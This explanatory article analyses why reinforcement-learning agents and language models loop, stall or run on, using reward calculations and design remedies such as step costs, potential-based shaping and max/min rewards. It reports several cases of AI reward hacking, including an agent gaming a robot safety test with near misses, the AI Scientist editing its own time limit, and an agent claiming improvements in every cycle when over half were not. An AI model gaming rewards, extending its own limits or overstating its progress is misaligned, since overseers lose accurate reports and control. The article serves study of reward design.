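Suppose the reward is 1 per metre of progress towards a distant goal. An agent that rides a circle of radius r travels 2πr metres. It gets 2r metres closer to the goal on one half of the circle and loses that ground without penalty on the other, so it earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden. Riding straight earns 1 per metre, but only until the agent arrives. The reward therefore made looping worthwhile, but training did not find the best loop, because the agent would have earned more by riding most of the way to the goal and circling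 there.

### Loops that are easier to learn than finishing

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) collects earlier reports of looping, including three from the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. In each game, the agent kept repeating a route that gave it a small reward. The paper calls these routes "sub-optimal" but gives no reward figures. If they were sub-optimal under the game's own score, a better policy existed and training failed to find it. The loop gives its reward soon and reliably, whereas the rest of the game may give a larger reward only after a long sequence of moves that the agent has never completed.

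The failure in NetHack is harder to explain. In this game, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success would teach them nothing, so researchers commonly use the game's score as the reward, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels, killing monsters.

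Whether staying there maximises the score may depend on the agent's skill. Suppose staying near the top earns 2 points per turn and going deeper earns 5. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that stays earns 2,000. A weak agent that goes deeper and dies after 100 turns earns 500, while a strong one that survives earns 5,000. Staying is the best choice for the weak agent until it learns to fight better, but it isn't the optimal policy, because in the theory that is the best of all policies, including those that require skills the agent hasn't learned yet.

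To encourage an agent playing Pokémon Red to explore, its developer, Whidden, rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those in its memory. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues quote Whidden's 2024 explanation that these rewards were "much easier to farm" than those from travelling to the next town. When Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

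Changing the reward ended the stalling, so the objective was at least part of the cause. The reward in town was easier to collect but not necessarily larger in the long run, since the rest of the map also contained new screens. Without figures for the long-run reward in each area, we can't tell whether staying in town was optimal or just easier to learn.

### Waiting to avoid a loss

Some agents stall because the available endings are bad. Pan and colleagues cite an agent that played Pong and learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. The agent was maximising a learned reward, not the game's score, so we would need that reward's values to know whether an endless rally was optimal.

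Under Pong's usual scoring, a player gains 1 for winning a point and loses 1 for losing it, and an endless rally scores 0. If the agent wins a fraction p of the points it tries to finish, each attempt is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is negative when p is below 1/2, so an agent that wins fewer than half of those points does better to keep the rally going, if it can.

A program called playfun avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. It uses a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tend to rise, and treats a rise as progress. It tries many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chooses the one that seems to make the most progress. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

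At that point the program was in a similar position to a delivery robot that can wait for free. Pausing was the best move available because continuing would have meant losing at once, but playfun had reached this position by playing badly. Its measure of progress may have contributed, since placing a piece earns a few points even if it leaves a gap.

Playfun paused for about a thousand frames in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. It kept generating random plans until one looked good, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Someone who stopped watching during the pause might have concluded that it had stalled for good, as it had in Tetris.

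Dharna and colleagues describe hide-and-seek agents whose playground originally had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall, then ran backwards behind it for ever. The seekers could never find them, so the hiders always won. Running away was optimal under the written objective. The researchers added walls round the playground and a penalty for leaving it.

In other cases, a bug lets the agent keep the episode from ending. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they collected the survival reward without facing any danger. Staying there may have been optimal in the buggy simulator, but fixing the bug would remove this way of stalling without any change to the reward.

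The survey also includes the AI Scientist, a research system based on language models. After an experiment hit its two-hour limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours. The account doesn't mention any reward for running longer, so we can't apply the same calculation.

### Staying still when finishing scores more

In the continuous mountain car, a standard test for learning agents, an agent may learn to stay still even though reaching the goal scores more. A car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. In the usual version, the agent chooses a force *a* between −1 and 1 at each step and loses 0.1*a*² points. It gains 100 points for reaching the top. An episode lasts at most 999 steps.

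Staying still scores 0. Using full force on all 999 steps would lose 99.9 points, so any drive that reaches the top in time scores more than staying still. With γ = 0.99, even a full-force drive scores above 0 if it takes fewer than about 240 steps, and a good driver needs only about 100 steps. So the objective doesn't explain the stalling. This agrees with Bertsekas and Yu's result that stalling can't beat finishing when finishing has a total cost of zero or less.

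The agent stalls because it is penalised for applying force before it has ever reached the top. If it chooses forces uniformly at random, it loses about 0.033 points per step, or 33 over a full episode. Random pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the car rarely climbs far. Unless roughly one episode in three reaches the top, the agent scores less on average than it would by staying still. Training then reduces the force, which makes success even less likely, until the car hardly moves.

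The failure therefore comes from how the agent is trained. With the same objective, an agent could discover the reward of 100 if it explored by pushing in the same direction for longer, or if it learned from a few successful drives.

### A safety test that collected near misses

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser et al., 2023) uses a learning agent to look for faults in a factory robot's collision avoidance. The agent controls a simulated worker and tries to provoke a collision. A run ends when the robot causes a collision, when it reaches its destination, or after 30 seconds. The agent receives a reward of between 100 and 200 for a collision, depending on speed. At each step without a collision, it receives e^(−d) if the robot is moving, where d is the distance between the worker and the robot, and nothing if the robot is standing still.

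The agent often learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step aside so the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. Sometimes this stalled the simulations completely. The researchers added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed too long in the laser scanner's field without a collision, but this only reduced the problem.

We can't tell from the published figures whether lingering earned more reward than a collision, because Huck and colleagues give neither the length of a step nor the discount factor. At a distance of 0.5, assuming metres, lingering earns 0.61 per step, so it takes 165 steps to match the smallest collision reward of 100, even if the robot never stops. With discounting, lingering for ever is better than a certain collision worth 100 only if γ is above about 0.994. Collisions were also uncertain because the robot was trying to avoid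 them, which made lingering relatively more attractive.

They then replaced the summed reward with a maximum. The agent earned nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the whole run, so repeated near misses earned no more than the closest one alone. The researchers found no further reward hacking, and the agent provoked more collisions. Average computing time fell in all nine set-ups.

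| Starting positions | Scanner range | Summed reward | Maximum reward | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | No scanner | 47:47 | 33:49 | 29% |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 42:13 | 34:23 | 19% |
| Crossing | 2 m | 47:50 | 25:34 | 47% |
| Overtaking | No scanner | 52:51 | 37:24 | 29% |
| Overtaking | 1.25 m | 77:45 | 34:57 | 55% |
| Overtaking | 2 m | 50:16 | 19:41 | 61% |
| Head-on | No scanner | 64:43 | 52:40 | 19% |
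| Head-on | 1.25 m | 77:03 | 42:47 | 44% |
| Head-on | 2 m | 48:44 | 28:28 | 42% |

Across the nine set-ups, the average fell from about 57 hours to 34. The total saving was 46% with a scanner and 25% without one. This fits the explanation, because the agent can't make the robot stop and start again without the scanner. The saving without a scanner may come from less time spent walking close to the robot, or from earlier collisions, which also shorten the runs. The study tested only one robot, with three runs for each configuration.

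The maximum is not a sum of step costs, so the theory applies only if we add the highest risk so far to the state. The agent then receives its whole reward at the end of the run, and prolonging the run increases that reward only if it leads to a more dangerous moment than any before.

### Do theorems about optimal policies describe trained networks?

A common objection is that theorems about optimal policies don't necessarily describe trained neural networks. Many learning methods use the reward to adjust the network, strengthening the computations that produced a highly rewarded action. The network doesn't need to represent the reward or treat it as a goal. The theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy also assume far more thorough exploration than most real agents do.

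The objection is right about motives. People who make it distinguish an agent that tries to increase its reward signal as an end in itself from one that has learned an unintended way to score, and the cases here are evidence only of the second kind. The CoastRunners network, for example, can go on circling after training, when it no longer receives the reward signal that shaped it. The theory of stochastic shortest paths doesn't depend on motives, because it compares the totals that policies earn, however the agent came to follow them.

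Training may also fail to find the optimal policy. The mountain car stays still when driving would score more, and the bicycle circles in the wrong place. Agents can also finish when looping would score more. Yadav and colleagues tried both of their navigation rewards on a weaker network. It succeeded 60.6% of the time with the flawed reward and 59.9% with the corrected one, so success rates alone would not have shown the flaw.

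Yadav and colleagues noticed the flaw when they trained a larger, pretrained network, which learned the loop. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it because their experiments were too small. Pan and colleagues observed a similar change in a traffic simulation, where the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. They wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that motorway traffic didn't have to slow down.

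When the reward is average speed, stopping one car can increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and that if another car joined them, all eleven would travel at 26. If that car stops instead, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3, although its passengers never arrive. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. In five cases, more capable agents did worse at the intended task, and in four of these the drop was sudden.

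Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one misses. So if looping scores better than finishing, a test in which a weak agent finishes is poor evidence that a stronger one will. Calculating both scores can reveal this risk before anyone trains the stronger agent, but it can't predict when the agent will find the loop.

The objection is weaker against a program like playfun, which scores possible futures at each decision and picks the best one it finds. The objective directly determines playfun's choice, although the program scores only a limited number of futures, over a limited distance ahead.

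The objection and the theory explain different parts of a trained network's behaviour. The navigation agent earned a reward for turning towards the goal, and could earn it again whenever it happened to leave the circle and come back. Training therefore strengthened the whole sequence, without the agent needing to calculate that its loop earned 0.21 per step. More training under the same reward probably wouldn't remove the loop, because stopping earned less.

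## Do language models stall for the same reasons?

Language models also loop and run on too long, usually because of how training turns a reward into changes to the model, or because the model has failed to learn the next useful step. Less often, the reward itself makes never finishing the best policy. The clearest cases come from rewards that researchers add up over the steps of a solution.

### Tokens as steps

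A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as one action in a decision process. The table follows the paper's description of a model answering a question and extends it to a model working as an agent.

| Shortest path problem | Answering a question | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
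| State | The question and the text so far | The task, the record so far and the condition of the computer |
| Action | The next token | The next tool call, such as a shell command |
| Move to the goal | The end-of-answer token | A call that declares the task done |
| Time limit | The maximum number of tokens | The maximum number of turns or hours |

In these experiments, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, with no discounting. Each token therefore has a cost of 0, and a correct ending has a cost of −1. This is the depot problem with free waiting and a payment for delivery. Stalling can't score better than finishing, but a correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns the same reward as one after 500.

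Negative rewards change this. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for no answer in the required format. If a model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is 1.5p − 0.5, which is negative when p is below 1/3. If it could write for ever with a reward of 0, it would do better never to answer questions that hard. The length cap and the −1 for giving no answer remove that option, so even a guess is better than running out of tokens.

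The comparison with language models is loose. A robot that waits returns to the same state, but a model that repeats a sentence enters a new one, because its text is now longer. The number of states is infinite unless the text's length is capped. A cap makes every policy end, so stalling can then only mean reaching the cap without a useful answer. Producing the end token also doesn't mean the model succeeded, since the same token ends right and wrong answers.

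In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model tight if it has zero probability of writing for ever, which is the closest counterpart of a proper policy. They prove that many popular families of language models are tight. If a model has finitely many states, a positive chance of ending from every state guarantees tightness. But a language model's chance of ending can shrink as the text grows, so a positive chance at every step may not be enough. Suppose that from the second token on, a model ends at token n with probability 1/n. The chance that it is still writing after N tokens is 1/N, so it is sure to stop, although its average length is infinite. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the chance that it is still writing never falls below one half. In general, a model is tight if its chances of ending at each step,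 given that it hasn't ended yet, add up to infinity (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023).

This applies to a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a small chance of ending has no effect.

### Why training can lengthen wrong answers

GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to each question. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

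GRPO also divides this signal by the answer's length, so a penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per token over 100 tokens and 0.001 per token over 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and favours short right answers over long ones.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens to penalise, so the total penalty is 1 in both cases. They propose instead that when training penalises an answer, it lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point.

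The two explanations are compatible. Penalising the end token pushes towards longer answers with or without division by answer length. The division makes this push ten times weaker for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100.

The experiments suggest that penalising wrong answers contributes to longer answers, but they don't cleanly separate the mechanisms. Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. It made wrong answers much shorter while accuracy held up, but because it removes both divisions at once, the result doesn't show how much each one mattered. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested only the division by standard deviation, using a number puzzle. With that division, answers grew faster and remained longer. Training only on the penalised answers reproduced the growth, but training only on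 the rewarded ones did not. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers likewise wrote more than one trained only on right ones.

PPO, an older method, shows a similar bias. Fatemi and colleagues used it to train a small model on four problems that the model always failed, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss, which training minimises, fell as the answers grew longer.

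In their set-up, credit for the final reward is multiplied by 0.95 for each token further back, so the total credit is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the difference between the final reward and what the program predicted just before the end. If the reward is 0.5 lower than predicted, the penalty averages about 10/T over an answer of T tokens, which is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. The penalty shrinks with length only because the program averages over tokens; if it took the sum, the penalty would stay near 10 however long the answer was. Liu and colleagues found this averaging in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

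By the three-way test for stalled agents, the fault is in the training method in the GRPO case and in the code in the PPO case. The reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on length. Fatemi and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate the effect from reward hacking.

### How much longer do wrong answers get?

The table combines measurements by Liu and colleagues, who counted characters, and Fatemi and colleagues, who counted tokens. R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3-Base after reinforcement learning.

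| Model | Unit | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Characters | 621 | 1,039 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Characters | 4,965 | 8,206 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Tokens | 3,518 | 11,519 | 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tokens | 3,204 | 10,436 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 | Tokens | 529 | 1,107 | 2.1 |

All the questions are school competition maths. Wrong answers are longer than right ones in every row, including the first, before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

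Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's right and wrong answers about eight times as long and left the ratio of their lengths unchanged. If a bias towards long wrong answers were the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than right ones. The comparison is imperfect because training also changed which questions the model got right. On 100 easier problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after early GRPO training while right ones stayed at 212, as expected from such a bias. The bias probably explains some of the growth in length, but much of it must have other causes.

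Fatemi and colleagues shortened answers with a second round of PPO on just eight problems that the model could sometimes solve. Across four tests, the 1.5B model's average answer length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The 7B model's average length fell from 5,249 tokens to 3,149, and its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.1%. These averages make the result look slightly better than it is, because accuracy fell by one to three points on all three maths tests and rose only on a multiple-choice science test, and because the researchers picked versions of the models partly for their short answers.

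Giving every token equal weight doesn't solve the problem either, because a long answer then counts for more in total. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on training a trillion-parameter model, calls the result "length inertia". Answers kept growing even on simple questions that the model got right on the first attempt. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but increased the reward only marginally.

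Training can also include a real step cost. Many methods penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and the penalty accumulates with each token. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) added a length bonus to offset it. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO with nothing to offset the penalty, on four problems that the model never solved. All rewards were equal, so all advantages were zero and only the penalty remained. The answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, as a step cost encourages, but the model still solved none of the problems.

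### Loops learned without a reward

Some models repeat the same passage until they reach their token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. On competition maths at temperature zero, a 1.5B Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32B version in 37%.

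OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that taught it looped in 4%. Rewards can't explain this difference, because the small model learned by imitating the larger one's text. If it had imitated the text perfectly, it would have looped no more often than its teacher. The small model also looped on 51% of hard problems, compared with 13% of easy ones.

Pipis and colleagues explain this with a model that can't tell which useful step comes next. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back over earlier work with probability 0.3. The step that makes progress is one of five, depending on the problem. A student that can't tell the five apart gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Its most likely move is then to go back, at 0.3, so at temperature zero it goes back every time, although the teacher would have made progress.

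Models trained on a small graph puzzle that recreates this situation did loop. Choosing moves at random got them out of the loop but didn't teach them which branch was right, so their accuracy stayed near chance. Similarly, real models largely stop looping at higher temperatures, but the students' answers remain longer than the teacher's. In shortest-path terms, randomness turns an improper policy into a proper but slow one.

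A second kind of loop comes from repeating a mistake. In one example, the model repeatedly made the same error, reached the same contradiction and started again. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because the more often a passage has appeared, the more confidently the model continues it.

### Rewards added up over reasoning steps

Sometimes the objective itself rewards extra steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the usual approach adds up the scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The scores below follow from the totals in the paper.

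| Step | Kind | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 2.71 |
| 4 | Calculation | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| 5 | Calculation | −0.53 | 3.08 |
| 6 | Calculation | 0.70 | 3.78 |
| 7 | Calculation | −0.70 | 3.08 |
| 8 | Calculation | −0.22 | 2.86 |
| 9 | Calculation | −0.32 | 2.54 |

The planning alone is worth 2.71, more than the whole attempt. Each further planning step of the same kind would add about 0.9. Without a length limit, an agent that planned for ever would earn unlimited total reward, like the robot that earns a credit for each step of waiting.

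Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour in training and called it "only thinking, not solving". When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training.

They then set a solution's value to that of its worst step, −0.70 here, so an extra step can no longer raise it. The researchers who tested the factory robot had replaced a sum with a maximum for a similar reason. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average score reached 49.3%, or 53.3% when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the correct final answer.

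Using the minimum also creates a bias towards taking very few steps, because another step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. In the example, planning and then stopping would score 0.75, while attempting the calculation scores −0.70. At training step 270, the run that relied only on process rewards began to produce empty answers or phrases such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which reads from left to right and rates such a phrase highly without taking into account that nothing follows. The choice of the minimum probably contributed, because writing more could not raise the score. Checking some final answers against the correct ones kept training stable.

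Even a check of the final answer can reward a model for repeating itself. In another run, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Circling and drowning in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of small grid games. In Boat Race, the agent earns a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress round the track. The instructions listed the possible moves but not the goal.

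GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells after step 36 of a 50-step episode. It mentioned the oscillation in its written reasoning but carried on. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, and these settled on the same loop. The loop earned the 7B and 14B models about 22 in visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that completed laps without this training, earned 24 in visible reward and 48 on the hidden score.

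Çağatan and Zhao describe the loop as a failure of exploration, since the trained models found it immediately and never tried a full lap. But the objective also contributed, because full laps earned only about 2 points more in visible reward. Even a model that had tried both would have gained little by choosing laps.

The opposite failure appeared in Island Navigation, where every step carries a penalty of 1 and the episode ends at the goal or in the water. Several models learned to walk straight into the water, which avoided the penalties for wandering. Reaching the goal was worth about 45, so this was a failure of training. One of the 14B runs learned to reach the goal.

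### A reward for passed tests

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122B-parameter agent to complete tasks by typing commands on a Linux computer, sometimes over more than 300 turns. At the end of each run, the agent received a reward of P/20, where P is the number of automatic tests its work passed.

The agent can't collect this reward by circling, because each test counts only once. But turns carry no penalty and rewards aren't discounted, so the agent gains nothing by finishing before its time runs out. It does better to continue whenever the expected gain from passing more tests exceeds the expected loss from breaking something that already works.

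In earlier experiments with a 27B model, the number of turns did grow out of control. Yang and colleagues tried several length penalties, but with one of them the runs still grew past 50 turns. For the larger model they used no length penalty, removed tasks with weak or exploitable tests from the training set, and monitored the number of turns. It rose from about 10 to 21, then levelled off after 60 training steps. The share of tasks solved on a separate benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, and part of that gain came after the runs had stopped getting longer. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't just padding its runs. However, the incentive to continue remained, and monitoring can only detect when an agent starts to follow it.

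The training system may also have failed to penalise some stalling. It started 560 runs for every 512 it needed and cancelled the slowest, so a run that stalled was likely to be cancelled without being penalised.

### What separates the runs that stall?

T1's results show that long runs often succeed, but that more turns don't help much when the agent can't find the next useful step. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 94 turns in testing, up from 32. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six tasks it failed, T1 ran for 164 to 473 turns before timing out. GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks, though it had a larger memory and could reason at length before acting.

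Lost memory is another cause. Long-running agents periodically summarise their history to save space, and in one of the team's training runs a wrong setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The agents repeated work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A penalty for length would not have restored their memory.

An agent can also stall because it mistakes activity for progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent try to improve a piece of work in repeated cycles. They kept the agent and its tools the same and varied only who decided whether to accept each change. Simulated users, whom the agent could not reach, measured the real effect of each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative.

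| Who decides | Basis for the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own verdict | Accepted everything, and lost 19% of the best result it had reached |
| A strong model acting as judge | The full work, each change and its own past verdicts | 44% of accepted changes made things worse, and it rejected 38% of real improvements |
| An outside check | The simulated users' response | Better results than when the agent judged itself |

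The agent is like the delivery robot that waits because it wrongly expects a colleague to collect the parcel. Each cycle seems to bring the goal nearer, so the agent has no reason to change its approach. Showing the agent measurements of each effect's size made little difference. The average result was 113 with the measurements and 110 when the agent learned only whether the outside check had accepted its change.

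False acceptances fell to zero on a second task, where the judge could verify success from the work itself. Software tasks with good tests also allow this, which may help explain why agents often finish them even when they take hundreds of turns. Park and Choi call their study a preliminary pilot, and its 54 cycles are too few to show how often agents stall on open-ended work.

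## How can a designer make finishing the cheapest course?

The simplest way to stop an agent stalling is to add a small cost to every step before the task ends. A designer can also reward progress, consider only policies that finish within a certain expected time, or let the agent give up for a fixed penalty. These remedies work under different conditions, and most affect both whether and how the agent finishes.

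### A small cost for every step

Bertsekas and Yu add a small cost δ to every step inside their solver, and a designer can also write this cost into the objective. Suppose the delivery robot can wait at no cost and the trip takes ten moves of cost 1. With δ = 0.01, the trip costs 10.1 and waiting forever has an infinite cost, so the robot makes the delivery.

They prove that this works if J* is finite, a proper policy exists and each state has finitely many actions. For any δ above zero:

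- The Bellman equation with δ added to every step has exactly one solution, which is the optimal cost of the altered problem.
- At least one policy is optimal for the altered problem, and every such policy is proper.
- As δ shrinks towards zero, the optimal cost of the altered problem tends to the best finishing cost Ĵ.

The second result holds because, when J* is finite, every way of staying away from the goal has an average cost per step of at least zero, so adding δ makes that average positive.

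For the third result, take any proper policy with cost C and an expected length of T steps. Its cost in the altered problem is C + δT, so the altered optimum is at most C + δT. The altered optimum is also at least Ĵ, because a proper policy attains it and δ only adds to that policy's cost. As δ shrinks to zero, C + δT falls to C. This is true of every proper policy, including the cheapest, so the altered optimum falls to Ĵ. For the robot, it lies between 10 and 10 + 10δ.

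With finitely many states and actions, for any small enough positive δ, the optimal policies of the altered problem have the lowest finishing cost and, among policies with that cost, the shortest expected time.

The method fails if an agent can earn more than δ per step by looping. If the robot earns a credit of 1 for each step it waits, a step cost of 0.5 still leaves it with a gain of 0.5 per step. On the patrol with q = 1/4, it earns 0.2 per step on average, so δ has to be above 0.2. The navigation agent that kept turning towards its goal also looped because its step penalty was too small.

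A designer can check a proposed extra cost per step, δ, with Guillot and Stauffer's test for negative transition cycles. If the test finds none with an extra cost slightly below δ, then every cycle has a positive cost at δ. With discounting, δ must also be large enough that waiting for ever costs more than finishing. For the robot, that means a δ of about 0.1 when γ = 0.99.

### Step costs during learning

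Cohen and colleagues use a similar device for an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities while repeating a task. All costs in their problem lie between 0 and 1. They raise every cost below a floor f to f instead of adding a constant, so a cost c becomes max{c, f}. With f = 0.01, each wait costs the robot 0.01, but the trip still costs 10.

The floor lets the learner measure time by cost, because an episode with a total cost of 10 can't last more than 10/f steps. It also distorts the objective slightly. If the best proper policy takes at most T★ steps on average, the floor adds at most fT★ to its average cost per episode.

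For their main algorithm, Cohen and colleagues set the step cost f to S²A/K, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. With 10 states and 4 actions, f is 0.01 for 40,000 episodes and 0.0001 for 4 million. If T★ is 100, the extra cost per episode is at most 1 in the shorter run and 0.01 in the longer one, so the total is at most 40,000 in both. A learner with more episodes can therefore use a smaller step cost without the total distortion growing.

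### How a step cost encourages haste

A step cost penalises slow policies more than fast ones, even when the designer would prefer a slow one. Suppose the robot has two routes to the customer. The careful route takes 100 steps and costs 5. The hasty route takes 10 steps and costs 8, because the robot sometimes damages the parcel.

| Step cost δ | Careful route, 5 + 100δ | Hasty route, 8 + 10δ | Robot's choice |
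|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Careful, if it has to finish |
| 0.01 | 6 | 8.1 | Careful |
| 1/30 | 8.33 | 8.33 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8.5 | Hasty |
| 0.1 | 15 | 9 | Hasty |

The hasty route costs 3 more but saves 90 steps, so the robot takes it once the step cost δ exceeds 3/90, or 1/30. If the robot could also go round a loop that earns 0.01 per step, any δ between 0.01 and 1/30 would prevent stalling without causing haste. If the loop earned 0.05 per step, no δ would lead to the careful route, and the designer would have to change what the loop earns, as the researchers testing the factory robot did when they replaced a sum with a maximum.

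Raising low costs to a floor can distort the agent's choice of route less than adding a constant does. If the careful route costs 0.05 at every step, a floor below 0.05 doesn't change its cost, and the agent switches to the hasty route only when the floor exceeds 0.08. But if one step of the careful route costs 5 and the other 99 are free, the agent switches at a floor of about 0.03, much as it does with an added constant.

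Discounting can leave no suitable step cost δ even when no loop earns anything. Suppose γ = 0.99, waiting costs nothing apart from δ, and each route's cost is spread evenly over its steps. At δ = 0.08, waiting for ever has a discounted cost of 8.0, the careful route 8.2 and the hasty route 8.4, so the robot waits. At δ = 0.09, the costs are 9.0, 8.9 and 8.5, so it takes the hasty route. The robot switches from waiting to the hasty route at about δ = 0.085, and the careful route does not have the lowest cost at any δ.

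### Bonuses that cancel round a loop

A learner can't tell from a step cost which moves bring it closer to the goal, so designers often add bonuses for progress. These bonuses can create a new reason to stall. Klassen's slides on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example with a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move along the line earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal along the line.

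| Reward | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bonus of 3 forward, penalty of 3 back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so without discounting or a time limit, its best policy is never to finish. The matching penalty cancels the bonus, so going forward and back has the same cost as it did originally.

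The slides present a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which established the general rule that a bonus is safe if it has the potential-based form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. For the bicycle, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. When γ = 1, the bonuses for going from A to B to C and back to A are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

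Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the same cancellation happens on any loop, whatever the potentials are.

With discounting, the bonuses from a single loop don't cancel exactly, but the total over an endless run is always −Φ(start), because the last term shrinks to zero. The total is the same for a run that ends in a state with zero potential. Each policy's value from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some problems. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore needs to know more about the task.

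A good potential can greatly speed up learning. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid where each step earned −1. Each attempted move went the intended way with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A square's potential was minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the reward the agent will collect from there on. A square eight moves away, for example, had a potential of −10.

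### The potential at the end of an episode

The rule holds only if the potential at the end of an episode doesn't depend on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore chooses the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

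Grześ had earlier suggested removing the bonus from the final move. That only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials. The 2017 paper shows that setting the potential to zero at every ending solves the problem, because the final move then cancels whatever the agent gained from potentials along the way. The course notes *Reward Shaping* do the equivalent for costs by subtracting the final state's potential from the final cost.

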